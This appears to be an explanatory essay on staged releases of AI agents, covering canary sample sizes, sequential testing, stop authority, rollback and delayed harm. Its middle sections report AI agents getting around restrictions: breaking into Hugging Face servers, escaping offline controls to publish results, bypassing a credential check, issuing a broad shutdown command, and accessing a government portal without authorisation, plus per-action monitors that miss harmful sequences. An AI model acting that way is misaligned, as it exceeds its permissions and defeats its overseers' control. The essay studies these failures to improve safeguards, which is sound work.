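The retailer should choose the share of tasks based on the failure rate it wants to detect. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 audited tasks without a failure, which would take 30 days if the new version handles 5% of tasks, or 6 days if it handles 25%. With weekly updates, the 25% release would leave only one day of full use before the next version. A retailer that wants meaningful trials with real customers will have to update less often.

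### Checking the results every day

Staff will check the results of a canary release daily so they can stop a bad version early, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the new version is as good as the old one, an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only when it is run once. Running it after each of ten equal batches of data raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

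*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) found that developers at Netflix, hoping to catch problems early, repeatedly ran canary tests designed for a single analysis. Repeating such tests produces more false alarms, which take up staff time and slow down releases. Waiting until a fixed date to analyse the results would avoid these extra alarms, but a serious fault could harm users in the meantime.

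Sequential tests solve this by keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often anyone checks and whenever they stop. The retailer can run a simple one by hand, starting with a score of 1 and multiplying it by 10 after each wrongful payment and by 0.991 after each task without one. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 1% divided by its probability at the limit of 0.1%. If the true rate is within the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

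The retailer therefore stops the release if the score reaches 20. This means stopping at the second wrongful payment if it comes within about 180 tasks, or at the third if it comes within about 435. With a complete audit, an agent that fails on 1% of tasks would trigger the rule after a little under 300 tasks on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops more general tests for counts of errors or other events.

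Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays instead of the average, because very long delays harm users with slow connections most. Their method also ends a test once any remaining difference between versions is too small to matter, so a good version isn't tested indefinitely.

In a canary release of this kind, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same period. Changing conditions are then less likely to distort the comparison, since a courier strike, for example, would affect both versions. A severe failure, such as giving out a customer's address, should stop the release at once, whatever the score.

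### Who stops the agent

Monitoring limits harm only if someone acts on the alerts. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had seen models reach the open internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued.

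OpenAI was faster in September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. A customer-service agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day would handle about 10,000 in that time.

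Lonkar therefore requires an explicit stop condition and a named authority for every canary release. The retailer should let the employee on duty stop the agent without asking the team that built it. A mistaken stop takes up some staff time, because people have to handle the cases until the agent is running again.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has described how a limited release of a model exposed failures that its tests had missed. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave access to a limited group of its own staff and monitored what the model did.

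When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the controls that kept it offline, then published the results on a public website because that was part of the task's general instructions. In another case, a check blocked the model from using a login credential. The model got around the check and openly explained that it was doing so on purpose.

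OpenAI's safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. The company concluded that each step can look acceptable even if the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A fraudster can exploit the same weakness by splitting a large claim into small refunds.

OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the observed failures into new tests, and says that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in use. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and prompt the user to choose whether to continue. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily.

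To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every miss to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, in its July 2026 post, it reported no serious circumvention since.

The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, since the company had little reason to invent embarrassing ones. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI reports its own results and gives neither the number of replays nor the share of misconduct that the monitor caught. It also acknowledges that the model may not repeat its misconduct in a replay, so a clean replay may just mean that the model behaved differently this time. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down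 every process the model was allowed to stop. It did no harm only because it happened to time out, and similar commands may not.

Tests built from past failures mainly detect those same failures. A model that keeps searching for ways around restrictions will probably find some that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's decision to restore only limited access, with continued monitoring, was therefore better supported by the evidence than a full release would have been.

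### What rollback can restore

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works very well when the fault is only in the software. In a write-up of a service outage, OpenAI describes a routing change that sent too much traffic to some of its resources. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18 p.m., and service was back to normal by about 5:19. The company is also adding limits on how much traffic a staged rollout can move at once.

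Restoring an agent is harder, partly because its memory has usually changed too. If the retailer restores last week's model and prompt but keeps this week's notes, it gets a combination nobody has tested. The retailer should save a copy of the memory before each stage and restore that too, while keeping a separate record of what the agent promised customers.

Updates and rollbacks can also take effect while an agent is partway through a case. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) mentions a system of long-running agents in which a software update could arrive mid-task. If the new version promises a customer a refund and is then rolled back, the old version may refuse it. The retailer can let conversations finish on the version that started them, or pass them to staff if the fault is dangerous.

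Some effects spread beyond the company's control. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its long-running model had published, but other participants in the public contest had already seen them. Several later record entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The publication did little harm, but a customer's private data or a working trick for deceiving the refund agent would have spread in the same way.

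The usual remedy is to keep actions reversible long enough to catch mistakes. The retailer can hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it if an audit finds an error. Lonkar would also record "compensating actions", which repair damage that a rollback doesn't undo. For example, the retailer might apologise to a customer and pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused. Neither remedy works once the agent has disclosed information.

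### Harm that appears later, or to other people

Staged release relies on failures appearing before the next stage begins. Suppose the retailer discovers wrongful payments only when it reconciles its accounts after 30 days. If it runs a 5% release for two weeks without a detected failure and then expands to all customers, the agent will have handled 3,340 tasks by the first reconciliation, compared with 300 if the release had stayed at 5%. Each stage should therefore last at least as long as a failure normally takes to appear, plus the time needed to collect enough tasks.

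That rule is hard to follow when nobody knows how long a failure takes to appear. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026, and that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, during a review of past activity. OpenAI told the Australian government a month later. Gradual harms, such as a user's growing reliance on a flattering chatbot, may take even longer to appear and may never produce an event that a monitor can count.

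The people at risk may also have had no say in the trial. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk that uses self-driving cars as its example, argues that testing without a safety driver is unsafe, even if the developer deploys in phases or builds up miles gradually. A pedestrian gets no benefit from the developer's data and cannot choose to avoid the test car. Keeping the trial small does not reduce the danger to people near that car.

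One reply, suggested by Bishop and colleagues' work, is that some uncertainty will remain until a system operates, and controlled growth at least keeps the risk at a level society has accepted. This is persuasive if the developer already has strong evidence that each car is about as safe as a human driver, because pedestrians already live with that risk. But if the trial is supposed to provide that evidence, the reply is unpersuasive, and the developer needs a protection that does not depend on the software being tested, such as a trained safety driver or a closed track.

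The same distinction applies to AI agents. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can appeal to staff and get the money later, so the retailer can reasonably try a new version on a few customers if it tells them how to appeal. By contrast, OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their systems, according to Mediafax. These organisations could neither consent nor prepare, so limiting the number of agents would not have made the trial fair to them, and the agents needed to be reliably isolated first.

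A limited release is unjustified if a single failure would be intolerable and nothing outside the agent would prevent it. Suppose the refund agent could disclose card details, each disclosure would cost 50,000 dollars, and the retailer could rule out only failure rates above 1%. Releasing the agent to 5% of cases for a week could then carry an expected loss of up to 35,000 dollars, so the retailer should remove its access to card details before the trial. A limited release is also unjustified if the harm would appear too late to affect the next decision, or if the retailer could answer the same question overnight by replaying old cases.
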